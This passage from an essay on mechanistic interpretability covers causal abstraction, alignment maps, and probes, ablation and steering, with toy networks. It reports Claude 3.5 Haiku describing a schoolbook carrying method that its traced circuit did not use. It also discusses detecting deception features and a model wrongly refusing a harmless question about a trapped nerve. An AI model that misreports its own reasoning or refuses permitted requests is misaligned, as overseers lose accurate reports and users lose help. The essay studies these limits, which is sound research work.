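A third criticism is that some features have no meaning by themselves. Programmers often use a variable to count how many times a step has run. Someone who didn't know the program and saw only which inputs went with high values of the variable would have trouble guessing its purpose. Networks may well contain features like this, and researchers who label features by the texts that activate them most strongly would then mislabel these or set them aside as uninterpretable.

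A longer list of features may not help either. For example, a network might represent coloured shapes using three features for colour and three for shape. A sparse autoencoder with room for more features might learn nine, one for each combination, and this longer list would hide that the network represents colour and shape separately.

A defender of the hypothesis could borrow Fodor's distinction and say that features are only the representations, while the weights that connect them act as rules and need not be features themselves. This accounts for the knight example, but it gives up the idea that a list of features is a complete account. For Cummins's version of the chess program, the list would include the values of the pieces and the squares they attack. Someone who read the whole list would not learn that the program brings its queen out early. She would have to work out what the rules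 lead to, or play against the program.

Language models may not contain anything like AlphaZero's search, so the example shows only that a system *can* have reasons that it doesn't represent. The method of Lindsey and colleagues doesn't settle the matter. It leaves a remainder that they can't interpret, which might consist of features that nobody has found yet, and it takes as given how the model moves information from one word to another.

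Researchers often need only the weak hypothesis. If they find a feature for deceiving the user, and suppressing it makes the model more honest, they have learned something whether or not everything else in the model is a feature. But if their list of features doesn't include one for deception, they can't infer that the model won't deceive anyone.

### Adding 36 and 59

Sometimes, however, the lack of an internal counterpart does show that an explanation is false. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the sum of 36 and 59. It answered 95, and when asked how, it said it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Schoolchildren learn this method, but the researchers did not find it when they traced the circuit.

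They found two parallel paths. One worked with approximate sizes. Its features for adding something near 36 to something near 60 fed a feature for a sum near 92. The other dealt only with last digits. Its features for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 fed a feature for a sum ending in 5. It takes both paths to get the answer, 95, which is the only number ending in 5 that lies within five of 92.

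The researchers traced the answer again in the longer conversation, where the model went on to describe its method, and found the same kinds of feature. They suggest that the mismatch arises because the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, but learned to add through whatever adjustments to its weights gave the right answers.

The model's description was partly right. It included adding 6 and 9, and the features for last digits do something close to that. The carrying, however, has no counterpart. If *a* and *b* are the tens digits of two numbers whose sum is below a hundred, the schoolbook method makes the sum's tens digit *a* + *b* + *c*, where *c* is 1 if the last digits add up to ten or more and 0 otherwise. For 36 + 59 this is 3 + 5 + 1 = 9. If the model had used this method, something inside it would have represented *c*, and setting that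 to 0 would have changed the answer from 95 to 85. In the traced circuit, the approximate sum determines the tens digit without using the total of the last digits.

The search didn't find the model carrying the one, but it misses too much to establish by itself that the model didn't also do this somewhere else. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gives satisfying results for about a quarter of the requests they try, and that even then it captures only a small fraction of what happens. However, they also found another route that leads to the right answer, which strengthens the case against the model's description.

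One of their experiments tested part of this route. The feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 is also active in some academic citations. In one citation, the journal's volume number was 36 and the year before the journal began was 1959, so the volume came out in 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the model predicted 1998. This is good evidence that the feature helps determine the last digit. The experiment didn't test carrying, because 6 + 9 and 9 + 9 both carry a one. A better test would be to ask for 36 + 59 and swap in a feature for last digits that add up to 1, if the model has such a feature. The schoolbook method would then give 81, because there would be nothing to carry, while the two paths would give 91.

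### Why the two cases differ

"I carried the 1" is a claim about a procedure, namely that a certain step took place between the question and the answer and that later steps used its result. If no such step took place, the claim is false, even if the answer is correct and the model would give correct answers to thousands of other sums.

"It thinks it should get its queen out early" is a claim about a disposition. It is true if the program tends to bring its queen out early across a wide range of games, and would do so in games nobody has played. To refute it, we would have to show that the queen usually stays at home, or comes out only when an opponent sets a particular trap. Finding no instruction about early queens in the program doesn't refute it. Something in the program must still produce the tendency, and in Cummins's version the preferences for aggressive moves and for low-value pieces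 produce it together.

The wording doesn't always reveal which kind of claim someone is making. If the designer had meant that the program considers when to develop its queen and decides on an early date, the remark would have been about a procedure, and it would have been false. Conversely, someone who says that a calculator "knows how to carry" may mean only that it gets such sums right. We have to ask what the speaker would accept as showing that the claim was wrong. (Whether a tendency like the chess program's is enough for a genuine *belief* is a further question.)

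Dennett himself required an internal event for one kind of psychological explanation. On his 1969 account, a person's real reason has to be the content of one of the events that cause her action. This is compatible with his later use of the chess program against Fodor, although *Personal and Subpersonal Explanation* observes that it comes surprisingly close to the idea of a language of thought. Alice's real reason for going to the office is whichever desire moved her on that occasion, and to find out which it was, we have to ask what happened in her. The remark about the queen doesn't give the program's real reason for any particular move. For example, when the queen attacked two pawns on turn four, the event that led to the move was about the pawns.

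Dennett's requirement is also weaker than Fodor's. He asks for an event with a certain content, but doesn't say that it must involve anything like a sentence. The activity of the Texas features might qualify even though it is spread out, if it has the content that the researchers ascribe to it.

Suppose an engineer says that a model refuses requests because it takes them to be harmful, but she can't find a feature for harmfulness inside it. She has to decide what she meant. If she meant that the model tends to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, she can check that without looking inside. If she meant that the harmfulness of *this* request, and not the user's nationality, led to *this* refusal, then something inside the model must have carried that information and affected the answer. Several features together could have done so, or a pattern that her method can't detect, so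 failing to find a single harmfulness feature isn't enough to show that she was wrong.

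## When does a network carry out the algorithm said to explain its behaviour?

When Claude 3.5 Haiku said that it had carried the 1, it described an algorithm, a series of steps that leads from a question to an answer. A network's steps aren't labelled, so it isn't obvious what would make such a description true. Different algorithms can give the same answers, so right answers alone don't show which one a network carries out. Geiger and colleagues propose that a network carries out an algorithm only if it also responds to interventions as the algorithm does. Causal abstraction is the precise version of this idea.

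### Algorithms as causal models

Their main example is a task that the psychologist David Premack introduced in 1983. The subject sees two pairs of things and has to judge whether both pairs show the same relation, either sameness or difference. The correct answer is yes for two diamonds and two smiling faces, because the items match within each pair. It is also yes for a diamond with a square and a smile with a frown, because the items differ within each pair. For two diamonds followed by a smile and a frown, the answer is no. Chimpanzees and two-year-old children can do this with some help from symbols, but pigeons have not shown that they can.

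One algorithm for the task checks whether the first pair matches, checks whether the second pair matches, and then checks whether the two answers agree. But someone could also get every answer right by memorising a table of answers.

To compare an algorithm with a network, we treat both as causal models. A causal model consists of variables, each with a range of possible values, and functions that determine each variable's value from the values of others. In the algorithm, let A₁ to A₄ be the four things, coded as 0 or 1. B₁ is 1 if A₁ = A₂ and 0 otherwise, and B₂ is defined the same way for A₃ and A₄. The answer C is 1 ("same") if B₁ = B₂ and 0 ("different") otherwise.

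An intervention replaces a variable's function with a fixed value. Given the input (1, 1, 1, 0), the algorithm sets B₁ to 1, B₂ to 0 and C to 0. If we fix B₂ at 1 instead, C becomes 1, even though the second pair still doesn't match.

In an *interchange intervention*, we run the model on one input, record the value that some variable takes, and then run the model on another input with the variable held at that value. Interpretability researchers often call this activation patching when they do it to a network.

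Now let L be the network, which is the low-level model, and H the algorithm, which is the high-level one. Let *i* be an intervention on the network, Lᵢ the network after that intervention, and Run(Lᵢ) the values of all its variables once it has run. We need two translations. The first, τ, turns a state of the network into a state of the algorithm, and the second, ω, turns an intervention on the network into an intervention on the algorithm. The algorithm abstracts the network if, for every intervention *i* that ω translates,

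τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i)).

For the left side, we change the network, run it and translate the result. For the right side, we make the corresponding change to the algorithm and run that. The equation requires both to give the same result, so the algorithm must match what the network would do under changes as well as what it normally does.

### A network built to pass the test

Geiger and colleagues give a small network that meets this condition. It has four inputs, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Its units use the function ReLU(*n*) = max(0, *n*), which turns negative numbers into zero. The first hidden layer computes

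h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄), h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃).

Let *a* be |x₁ − x₂|, which equals h₁ + h₂, and let *b* be |x₃ − x₄|, which equals h₃ + h₄. If the inputs are all 0 or 1, *a* is 0 when the first pair matches and 1 when it doesn't, and *b* does the same for the second pair. The second hidden layer computes ReLU(*a* − *b*), ReLU(*b* − *a*), *a* and *b*. The output is

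y = ReLU(|a − b| − 0.99(a + b)),

and an output of zero means "same". If both pairs match, everything is zero. If neither does, the expression in the outer brackets is −1.98, which ReLU turns into zero. If only one pair matches, the output is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, which means "different".

The last two weights have to be −0.99. With +0.99, two mismatched pairs would give 1.98 and the network would wrongly output "different". *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger network of the same design, and its formula subtracts the corresponding terms.

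The translation τ maps each input of the network to an input of the algorithm. It sets B₁ to 1 if h₁ = h₂, B₂ to 1 if h₃ = h₄, and C to 1 if the output is zero. It omits the second hidden layer, which has no counterpart in the algorithm.

Given (1, 1, 1, 0), the first hidden layer takes the values 0, 0, 1 and 0. Then *a* is 0, *b* is 1, and the output is 0.01. Given (1, 1, 1, 1), h₃ and h₄ are both 0. If we rerun the network on the first input but swap in these values of h₃ and h₄, *b* becomes 0 and so does the output, which now means "same". The corresponding change to the algorithm sets B₂ to 1, which changes C from 0 to 1, so the network and the algorithm agree.

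They also agree on every other swap. A mismatched second pair can set h₃ and h₄ to 1 and 0 or to 0 and 1, but *b* is 1 and the output is the same either way. In Woodward's terms, the exact values of h₃ and h₄ are irrelevant to the output once we know B₂.

However, suppose we set h₃ and h₄ both to 1, which no input would do. They are equal, so τ would classify them as a matching pair. But *b* would be 2, and with a matching first pair the output would be 0.02, or "different". Geiger and colleagues avoid this by defining τ only for values that some input produces. Interchange interventions on these units automatically stay within that limit, which is an advantage over setting units to arbitrary values.

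This network passes the test easily because its designers kept the two pairs separate. The values of h₃ and h₄ depend only on the second pair and carry all the network's information about it, so swapping them has the same effect as swapping the pair. A network trained on the task may not keep the pairs separate.

### Finding the algorithm in a trained network

Researchers trained a network on this task, and it learned to answer correctly. They looked for units that played the roles of B₁ and B₂, as h₁ to h₄ do in the hand-built network, but found none. They found the algorithm only after rotating the activation space.

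Two units are enough to show why a rotation could help. Suppose *p* is 1 if the first pair matches and 0 otherwise, and *q* is the same for the second pair. The network has one unit with the value (*p* − *q*)/√2 and another with the value (*p* + *q*)/√2. If only the first pair matches, both units are at about 0.71. If only the second does, they are at about −0.71 and 0.71. We want to replace *p* in the first case with *p* from the second. Swapping the first unit's value changes both *p* and *q*, and swapping the second's changes neither. But if we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, *p* and *q* become the coordinates. We can then swap *p* alone and rotate back, which sets both units to zero.

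*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search, a method for finding such rotations. A researcher first decides how many of the new coordinates will stand for each variable in the algorithm. Training then adjusts the rotation, but not the network's weights, until swapping those coordinates changes the network's output as the algorithm predicts. The researcher then tries swaps that weren't used in training. The *interchange accuracy* is the proportion of these swaps for which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

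The method found a perfect match for the same-or-different relation. It found another in a second experiment, on whether one word entails another, as "poodle" entails "dog". But further analysis showed that the part that seemed to represent entailment could be broken down into representations of the two words. The perfect score alone would have led readers to think that the network stored the relation there, when it had stored the two words. The representation of sameness could not be broken down in this way.

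A perfect score also doesn't show that a network uses one algorithm rather than another. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) report that Maxime Méloux and colleagues found in 2025 that one algorithm can fit many circuits, and vice versa. Sun and Toneva conclude that matching an algorithm is necessary for a network to be using it, but not sufficient.

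It is sometimes harmless for a network to fit more than one algorithm. For example, "check whether the first pair matches, then work out the rest in one step" describes the three-step algorithm in less detail, so a network could fit both. It is more worrying if almost any algorithm would fit.

### Rocks and walls

Philosophers faced a similar problem in saying what makes a physical object run a program. In 1967 Hilary Putnam proposed that the object's states must correspond to the program's states and follow one another in the right order. In 1988 he argued that ordinary objects meet this standard for any simple program. John Searle made a similar point in 1992, saying that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar.

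Suppose a program passes through the states P, Q, P, Q. A rock warming in the sun passes through four slightly different physical states, *r*₁ to *r*₄. We can define P as being in *r*₁ or *r*₃, and Q as being in *r*₂ or *r*₄. The rock then goes through the program's states in the right order. We could do the same for any other program with four steps, so we learn nothing about the rock by saying that it runs this one.

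David Chalmers replied in 1996 that matching one sequence of states is not enough for an object to run a program. The object must have separate parts for the separate parts of the program's state, and these must affect one another in the corresponding ways, including in situations that never arise. We have no reason to think the rock would have gone from Q to P if it had started in Q. Causal abstraction includes a requirement of this kind, so it seemed safe from the argument about rocks.

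We can't safely say that a network carries out an algorithm if we can redescribe the network's states however we like. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a circuit with two inner parts, D₁ and D₂. D₁ records whether the first pair of inputs matches, but nothing else depends on it. D₂ works out the final answer from all four inputs, and the output copies D₂. This doesn't look like the three-step algorithm, since no part of the circuit records whether the second pair matches.

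But suppose we define B₁ as D₁, and B₂ as 1 if D₁ = D₂ and 0 otherwise. Then for every input, B₂ is 1 exactly when the second pair matches. The definitions also work for interventions. Given (1, 1, 1, 0), D₁ is 1 and D₂ is 0, so B₁ is 1 and B₂ is 0. Under the algorithm, changing B₁ to 0 and leaving B₂ alone would change the answer to "same". To keep B₂ at 0, D₁ and D₂ must differ, so when we change D₁ to 0 we must also change D₂ to 1. The output then changes to "same", matching the algorithm, but only because we changed D₂, which already held the answer.

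### Any algorithm in any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that something like this is possible for almost any network. To pair a network's activations with an algorithm's variables, researchers first redescribe the activations using a function called the alignment map. In the trained network above, this map was a rotation, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any reversible function. Sutter and colleagues show that if any reversible function is allowed and five assumptions hold, every algorithm for a task abstracts every network that solves the task.

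Sutter and colleagues make five assumptions. The first is that the possible inputs can be numbered one by one, as strings of text can. The second is that different inputs never produce the same activations at any layer. The third is that, for every possible output, each layer has some activations that would lead to it. The fourth is that the network is large enough for the algorithm's variables to fit into it in the right order, and the fifth is that the network solves the task. Sutter and colleagues admit that the second and third can fail, but give reasons to think that language models come close to meeting them.

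Roughly, the second assumption means that activations identify the input they came from, so an alignment map can work like a lookup table of the values the algorithm's variables would have for that input. The third means that, after any swap, the map can pick activations that lead to the output the algorithm would give.

The theorem shows that such a map exists, but not that anyone could find it, so Sutter and colleagues tried to find some by training. They used three kinds of alignment map: one that left the units as they were, one that could rotate or reflect the activation space, and one that was itself a reversible neural network. On the same-or-different task, with a network of three hidden layers, the neural-network maps gave nearly perfect interchange accuracy at every layer. The rotations worked much less well at the third layer than at earlier ones, which on its own might suggest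 that the variables are no longer there by the third layer. With the neural-network maps, accuracy was over 80% even for an untrained network with random weights.

The next experiment used Pythia, a family of language models available in several sizes and at many stages of training. The models had to finish sentences in which two people are introduced and one gives something to the other. If Juana and Kristi find a mango, and Kristi gives it to someone, the next word should be "Juana". The algorithm has one inner variable, which records whether the giver is the person mentioned first or second. It then outputs the other person's name.

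Only the larger models tested, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, had learned to do this. But with a powerful enough alignment map, interchange accuracy was 100% at every model size for models with random weights, which couldn't do the task at all.

This is possible because every swap passes through the alignment map. If the map is a neural network trained to choose the right activations, it can learn the task and use the language model for little more than outputting the answer. A perfect score may then reflect what the map has learned and give no evidence about the language model.

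Sutter and colleagues couldn't fit one algorithm to the network for the same-or-different task. This algorithm copies the first item into an inner variable and then works out the answer directly. Interchange accuracy stayed at about 50% with every kind of map. They think the neural networks they used as maps were too small, because further experiments suggested that the activations do contain the identity of the first item. If that is right, the failure does not rule out that the network uses this algorithm.

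### Is it a problem if every algorithm fits?

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and still regard causal abstraction as a good account of carrying out an algorithm. In their view, the network does implement every suitable algorithm, but not every true claim of implementation explains much. They point out that each map gives us a way to control the network, because it specifies which internal changes will have the effects the algorithm predicts. Woodward's view of explanation seems to require nothing more, at least for a fixed set of inputs and outputs.

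This kind of control isn't very useful if we need to know everything about the network to get it. Anyone who could construct the map in the proof would already know which activations lead to which outputs, so she could make the network output "same" by setting the activations that lead to it, without using the algorithm.

If the theorem's assumptions hold for Claude 3.5 Haiku and the model adds two-digit numbers correctly, then there is some alignment map on which it carries the 1, which matches its own description of its method. On the most permissive view, that description would be true, and so would the description of any other method that gives the right sums. Geiger and colleagues could reply that most of these descriptions are useless as explanations. But someone who asks whether the model carried the 1 wants to know which method it used, and an answer that fits all of them doesn't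 tell her. It seems better to say that the model didn't carry the 1 unless we can find the carrying using a map that is justified independently.

### Restricting the alignment map

Researchers usually restrict the maps to linear ones, such as rotations, to which the theorem doesn't apply. They have used these to look for variables involved in arithmetic, factual recall and many other tasks. One reason to prefer linear maps is that if we can read something off the activations with a simple weighted sum, later layers can probably do so too. Neuroscientists often use linear maps for a similar reason when they compare brain activity with computational models.

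This assumes that networks store the relevant information linearly, which they may not always do. In 2024 Róbert Csordás and colleagues trained small networks to repeat sequences of symbols. They found that a direction in the activations represented a symbol, and the distance along that direction represented the symbol's position in the sequence. When the same symbol occurred twice, the networks stored both positions along a single line at different scales, so no rotation would give each position its own coordinates.

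Geiger and colleagues say there is no known case of a large language model storing a causal variable non-linearly, but Sutter and colleagues think there is strong evidence that networks store some concepts this way. Their disagreement is partly about how to classify the same findings. For instance, Joshua Engels and colleagues showed that some features of language models need more than one dimension. Sutter and colleagues count this as evidence against linear storage, but Geiger and colleagues don't.

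If the assumption is wrong, a researcher who tries only linear maps will sometimes miss an algorithm that the network uses. She also can't use her results to show that the assumption is right, because she never tried any other maps. And even linear maps may be powerful enough to produce false positives. Sutter and colleagues found that the interchange accuracy with linear maps was sometimes higher than the network's own accuracy on the task, which suggests that these maps can learn part of the task themselves.

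Another option is to allow any map but give less credit to complicated ones. Researchers who use probes have argued for years about how to do this, because a large enough probe can also learn a property itself instead of reading it off the activations. Some compare the probe's accuracy with how well it learns arbitrary labels, and others measure how much information is needed to describe the probe. Sutter and colleagues note that these researchers never settled on one method.

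Penalising complexity assumes that we can measure it in a way that reflects what is easy for the network. A map may have a short formula but extract something that the later layers can't use, or it may look complicated to us but resemble what those layers do. Comparing maps of different sizes can still be informative. For the Pythia model with 410 million parameters, alignment maps with eight layers gave nearly perfect results throughout training. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect accuracy only as training went on. With linear maps, accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's ability to do the task, which began to appear around training step 3,000.

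The model's random starting weights are a useful control. If a map fits the algorithm equally well before and after training, the fit doesn't show that the model learned the algorithm. If the same kind of map fits only after training, it is reasonable to think that training created the structure that makes the fit possible. Sutter and colleagues are inclined to see the results for linear maps as support for linear storage, though they can't give a formal argument for this.

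### Testing on new kinds of input

Geiger and colleagues put more weight on whether the algorithm helps us predict what the network will do with inputs we haven't tried. Suppose a child succeeds at the same-or-different task with shapes and faces, and we think she uses the three-step algorithm. If she can also tell an arrow pointing up from one pointing down, we would expect her to succeed with shapes and arrows. If she failed, we would conclude that her method for the faces was more limited than we had thought.

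We can test an alignment map in a similar way. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with completely different names, the interchange accuracy was low, as we would expect if the map had memorised facts about particular names. Their maps did work on new sentences with familiar names, so testing on a random held-out portion of the examples isn't enough. The new inputs have to differ in a way that would make a lookup table fail but not the algorithm.

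A linear map passed a test more like this in a study by Jing Huang and colleagues, which Geiger and colleagues cite. The models' task was to determine whether a price lay between two numbers. Changing the currency from dollars to Turkish lira doesn't affect the correct answer, but it can make a model answer wrongly. Locating the algorithm's variables inside the models helped the researchers predict how well the models would do on such variants, including some where other methods of prediction could fail.

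The test assumes that we can tell which new inputs belong to the same task. Even the hand-built network fails if we extend the task a little. Suppose the inputs can be any numbers, and we give it (0.001, 0, 1, 0). Neither pair matches, so the algorithm's answer is "same". But *a* is 0.001 and *b* is 1, so the network's output is 0.999 − 0.99 × 1.001, or about 0.008, which means "different". We could say that the network doesn't check whether numbers are equal, or that it does so only for 0 and 1, but this choice matters less than knowing where the algorithm stops predicting the network's answers.

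A failure can also be hard to interpret. If a map doesn't work for new names, the map may be wrong, or the model may handle those names differently. Checking the model's accuracy on the new names would help, because an algorithm that gives the right answers can't fully explain wrong ones.

Researchers might also use what they know about the subject of the task. *Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a position paper, argues that theories of language can supply falsifiable limits on alignment maps. This would make it harder to choose a map just because it gives a good score. But a model might process grammar in a way no linguist has described, and limits based on existing theories would then hide it.

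The test on new kinds of input seems the most important of these restrictions, because it checks something we wanted from the explanation anyway. Linear maps are a sensible place to start, but a researcher who gets a high score with one should still test it on the same network with random weights and on inputs that a lookup table wouldn't cover.

### Comparing two networks

Sun and Toneva ask whether two networks use the same algorithm, without specifying the algorithm in advance. They make variants of each network by altering parts that don't affect how it does the task, then measure how similar the networks' activations are. If two networks use the same algorithm, a variant of the first should be no more similar to the first than to the second.

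They tried this on models they had built by hand to check whether a list contains each number from one to ten exactly once. Four of their six algorithms sorted the list first, and the other two looked for duplicates by counting. On a scale from zero to one, different sorting algorithms scored 0.43 with each other on average, but only 0.01 with the counting algorithms. All the models were at least 96% accurate, so their answers alone would hardly have distinguished them.

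Sun and Toneva also compared Pythia models with GPT-2 models on the task of naming who receives something. Earlier studies had found that the two families use different circuits for this task. The average score was 0.13 between the families, and 0.73 and 0.92 within them. If a small model and a large one use the same algorithm, researchers could study the small one and apply what they learn to the large one.

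However, Sun and Toneva measure similarity by how well a linear function can turn one network's activations into the other's, so they still need an assumption about how networks store information. We can also learn from a high score that two networks work alike, but not how either works.

### What the algorithm leaves open about psychology

If a network passes every reasonable test for the three-step algorithm, we have a good explanation of how it tells whether two relations are the same. But carrying out an algorithm can't be enough for having beliefs about what its variables stand for, because three logic gates wired together would also pass the tests, and nobody would say that the gates had noticed that two faces were smiling.

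Whether the equation τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i)) holds doesn't depend on what we take its variables to stand for. We can call B₂ "the two faces have the same expression", "the two arrows point the same way" or simply "B₂" without affecting the result. The equation therefore leaves open what would make it right to say that part of a network represents one of these things.

Even in a person, the algorithm would explain how she works out the answer but not why she gives it, as in Drayson's restaurant bill example. If a child deliberately gave the wrong answer to tease the experimenter, the algorithm might still have run in her exactly as before.

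We could try to include psychological states as variables in the high-level model. For a language model that refuses requests, B might be "takes the request to be harmful" and C "refuses". Suppose researchers find the coordinates for B and record their values while the model processes a request for a nerve agent. They then swap those values in while it processes a request for a pancake recipe, and the model refuses. This result fits the psychological explanation and a high-level model in which B is "the request contains an alarming word" equally well, so the researchers would still have to try questions like the one about a trapped nerve to distinguish the two.

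If "harmful" did better in that comparison, researchers would still need to know whether B also affects how the network describes the request. They could test this by adding that description to the high-level model as another effect of B and checking whether the same swap changes it too.

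## When does an internal feature explain a behaviour, and not merely accompany it?

Suppose researchers find a direction in a language model's activations that is active whenever the model refuses a request. Activity along that direction might cause the refusals, or it might be a side effect of whatever does, just as a falling barometer accompanies a storm without causing it. Researchers use probes, ablation and steering to distinguish the two cases, but each method can lead them to the wrong conclusion, even in a network small enough to work through by hand.

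### A network with three inner units

The network's input, x, is 0 or 1. Unit u copies x. Unit c copies u, but nothing in the network depends on c. Unit d is 0 whichever input the network gets. The network answers "yes" if

u + d ≥ 1

and "no" otherwise, so it answers yes to 1 and no to 0. Setting a unit to 0 is a simple form of ablation, and setting it to 1 is a simple form of steering.

| Test | u | c | d |
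|---|---|---|---|
| Can a probe read the input from it? | yes | yes | no |
| Does setting it to 0 change an answer? | yes | no | no |
| Does setting it to 1 change an answer? | yes | no | yes |

Only u explains these answers. A researcher who relied on probes would also have counted c as an explanation, because it carries the same information as u, but c has no effect. One who relied on steering would have counted d. Setting d to 1 when the input is 0 changes the answer to yes, so d is a cause of the answer on Woodward's account. But d has the same value for both inputs, so it can't explain why the network answers them differently.

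Ablation gave the right result here, though only because no other unit makes up for the loss of u.

### Carrying the information

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three conditions that a pattern of activations must meet before we say that it represents a property of the input. The weakest is that the activations carry information about the property. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, express this as *mutual information*, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces our uncertainty about another. For activations *h* and a property *Z*, it is

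I(*h*; *Z*) = H(*Z*) − H(*Z* | *h*),

where H(*Z*) is our uncertainty about *Z*, measured in bits, and H(*Z* | *h*) is what remains of it once we know *h*. If the small network gets 0 and 1 equally often, we start with one bit of uncertainty about its input. Learning the value of u or c removes all of it, and learning the value of d removes none.

Networks can carry information that they don't use. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies from 2021. Abhilasha Ravichander and colleagues found that models encoded linguistic properties that they didn't need for their task. Yanai Elazar and colleagues found that a probe's accuracy in detecting a property was not a reliable guide to how much that property mattered to the model's behaviour. Similarly, researchers can tell from activity in many parts of a person's visual system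 what category of thing she is looking at, but only some of that activity predicts how she will categorise it.

Researchers can also mislabel the information. In interpretability, "feature" can mean either a part of a network or a property of the input, such as being about the Golden Gate Bridge. Williams and colleagues recommend keeping these apart, as philosophers do when they distinguish the *vehicle* of a representation from its *content*. Unit u is a vehicle, and its content is that the input is 1. A researcher who trains a probe finds a possible vehicle, but she chose the content herself when she labelled the examples. If all her harmful requests were longer than her harmless ones, the probe may have learned to detect length.

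A label can also fit one set of texts but not another. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a 2021 study of a unit in the language model BERT. In one dataset, the sentences that activated the unit most strongly shared an obvious pattern, but the pattern disappeared when the researchers used a different dataset.

### Using it

Harding's second condition is that the system uses the information to perform its task. The usual test is to remove the information and see whether the system does worse. In the small network, u passes this test and c fails it.

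Because the condition mentions a task, the same activations can represent a property for one task and not for another. A direction might carry information about harmfulness that a model uses to decide whether to refuse requests, yet have no effect when the model translates the same requests into French. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that this makes claims about representation less general and so less explanatory. The objection is fair if we want a list of everything a model represents. But to explain refusals, we need to know whether the model uses the direction when refusing, not when translating. Cummins defined functions relative to an ability for much the same reason.

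### Getting it wrong

The third condition is that the activations can misrepresent the property. To test this, a researcher copies activations from an input that has the property into a run on one that lacks it (an interchange intervention) and checks whether the system now treats the second input as though it had the property. Suppose she runs the small network on 1, records the value of u, and puts that value into a run on 0. The network answers yes, as if its input were 1. Copying c has no effect, and neither does copying d, which is 0 in both runs. Steering wrongly suggested that d mattered because it gave d a value it never has in ordinary use.

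Harding includes the third condition because, if representing something explains why a system succeeds, misrepresenting it should explain why the system fails. *Representation in large language models* replies that neither representing nor misrepresenting something explains anything on its own, so a test for representation doesn't need the condition. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) also finds the condition redundant for belief.

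The behaviour that people want explained is often a mistake. When a model refuses to discuss a trapped nerve, for example, the natural explanation is that it mistook a harmless question for a harmful one. A direction that represents harmfulness can explain this refusal only if the model uses it and it can be active when the request is harmless. If researchers test the direction only on requests that the model handles correctly, they won't find out whether it can be active by mistake.

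### When the rest of the network reacts

Now change the small network so that d has a job. Let

d = max(0, x − u).

Since u copies x, d is still 0 for both inputs, and someone who only watched the network would notice no difference. But if she sets u to 0 when the input is 1, d becomes 1 and the network still outputs yes. Ablating u now makes it look as if u does nothing, although u produces every yes in ordinary use. To see u's effect, she has to hold d at 0 while ablating u.

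Parts of language models can also compensate for one another. An attention head is one of several units that work in parallel within a layer's attention operation. Hu and colleagues report that when Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda ablated attention heads in a 2024 study, later parts of the network partly made up for the loss, more on some inputs than on others. So if ablating a head has little effect, the head may do little, or other parts of the network may be compensating for its loss.

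*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes two standards for circuits. A circuit is *complete* if removing any set of its parts affects the circuit on its own about as much as it affects the whole network. It is *minimal* if every part affects what the circuit does, at least when some of the others are removed. In the changed network, u by itself is not a complete circuit. Without u, the circuit would output no for 1, but the whole network still outputs yes because d takes over. Adding d makes the circuit complete, but adding c as well would make it no longer minimal.

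Whether d belongs in the explanation depends on what we want to explain. It contributes nothing to the network's ordinary answers, but it explains why the network still gives those answers when u is damaged.

Ablation can exaggerate a part's contribution as well as hide it. Timothy Otchy and colleagues studied a region of the zebra finch's brain involved in song. Suddenly silencing the region impairs the bird's singing at once, but if researchers permanently destroy it, the singing suffers at first and later recovers. Hu and colleagues explain that sudden silencing disrupts circuits downstream, so the immediate damage to the song is a poor measure of what the region itself does.

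The result can also depend on the value the researcher substitutes for a unit's activity. Suppose the small network answered yes whenever u + d was at least 0.5, with d idle again. Setting u to 0 would change the answer for input 1 from yes to no. Setting u to its average value, 0.5, would not change that answer, but it would change the answer for input 0 from no to yes. Both are common ways to ablate a unit, so a report that "ablating u changed the answer" doesn't mean much unless it includes the method.

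### What a part does, and how the parts fit together

Hu and colleagues also distinguish showing that a part matters from knowing what it does. Suppose that ablating a direction stops a model from refusing a request for a nerve agent. The direction might represent harmfulness, or it might help the model to word refusals, and the ablation is equally good evidence for both. To decide between them, researchers could ask the model to write a bank's polite rejection of a loan application, which is a harmless request that still requires the wording of a refusal. Ablating the direction should spoil the letter if the direction helps with wording, but not if it represents harmfulness.

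Hu and colleagues recommend planning experiments this way in general. Researchers should state what operation they think a part performs, then work out which later quantities should change, and which shouldn't, when they interfere with that part.

An account of what part of a model does may also hold only in the conditions where researchers tested it. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind spent months tracing how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, performed one task. According to AI Frontiers, the parts they identified did less well when the format of the task changed slightly, which suggests other parts were involved too.

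Even if we know what each part does, we may not know how the parts depend on one another. While a mouse waits to make a movement it has prepared, the activity of neurons on both sides of its motor cortex predicts the movement. Each side might sustain this activity alone, or each might need the other. Nuo Li and colleagues (2016) briefly silenced one side and found that its activity quickly returned to the pattern for the planned movement. When they silenced both sides, the pattern had not returned by the end of the wait. They needed both results to conclude that either side can keep the plan going and restore it in the other.

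An explanation can be useful without including all of this. To say that the model refused because a certain direction was active, we need to know only that the direction's activity affected the refusal. To say that it refused because it represented the request as harmful, we also need to know that the direction represents harmfulness rather than polite rejection. How the parts are organised matters most when we want to know what would happen if several changed at once.

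### Features from sparse autoencoders

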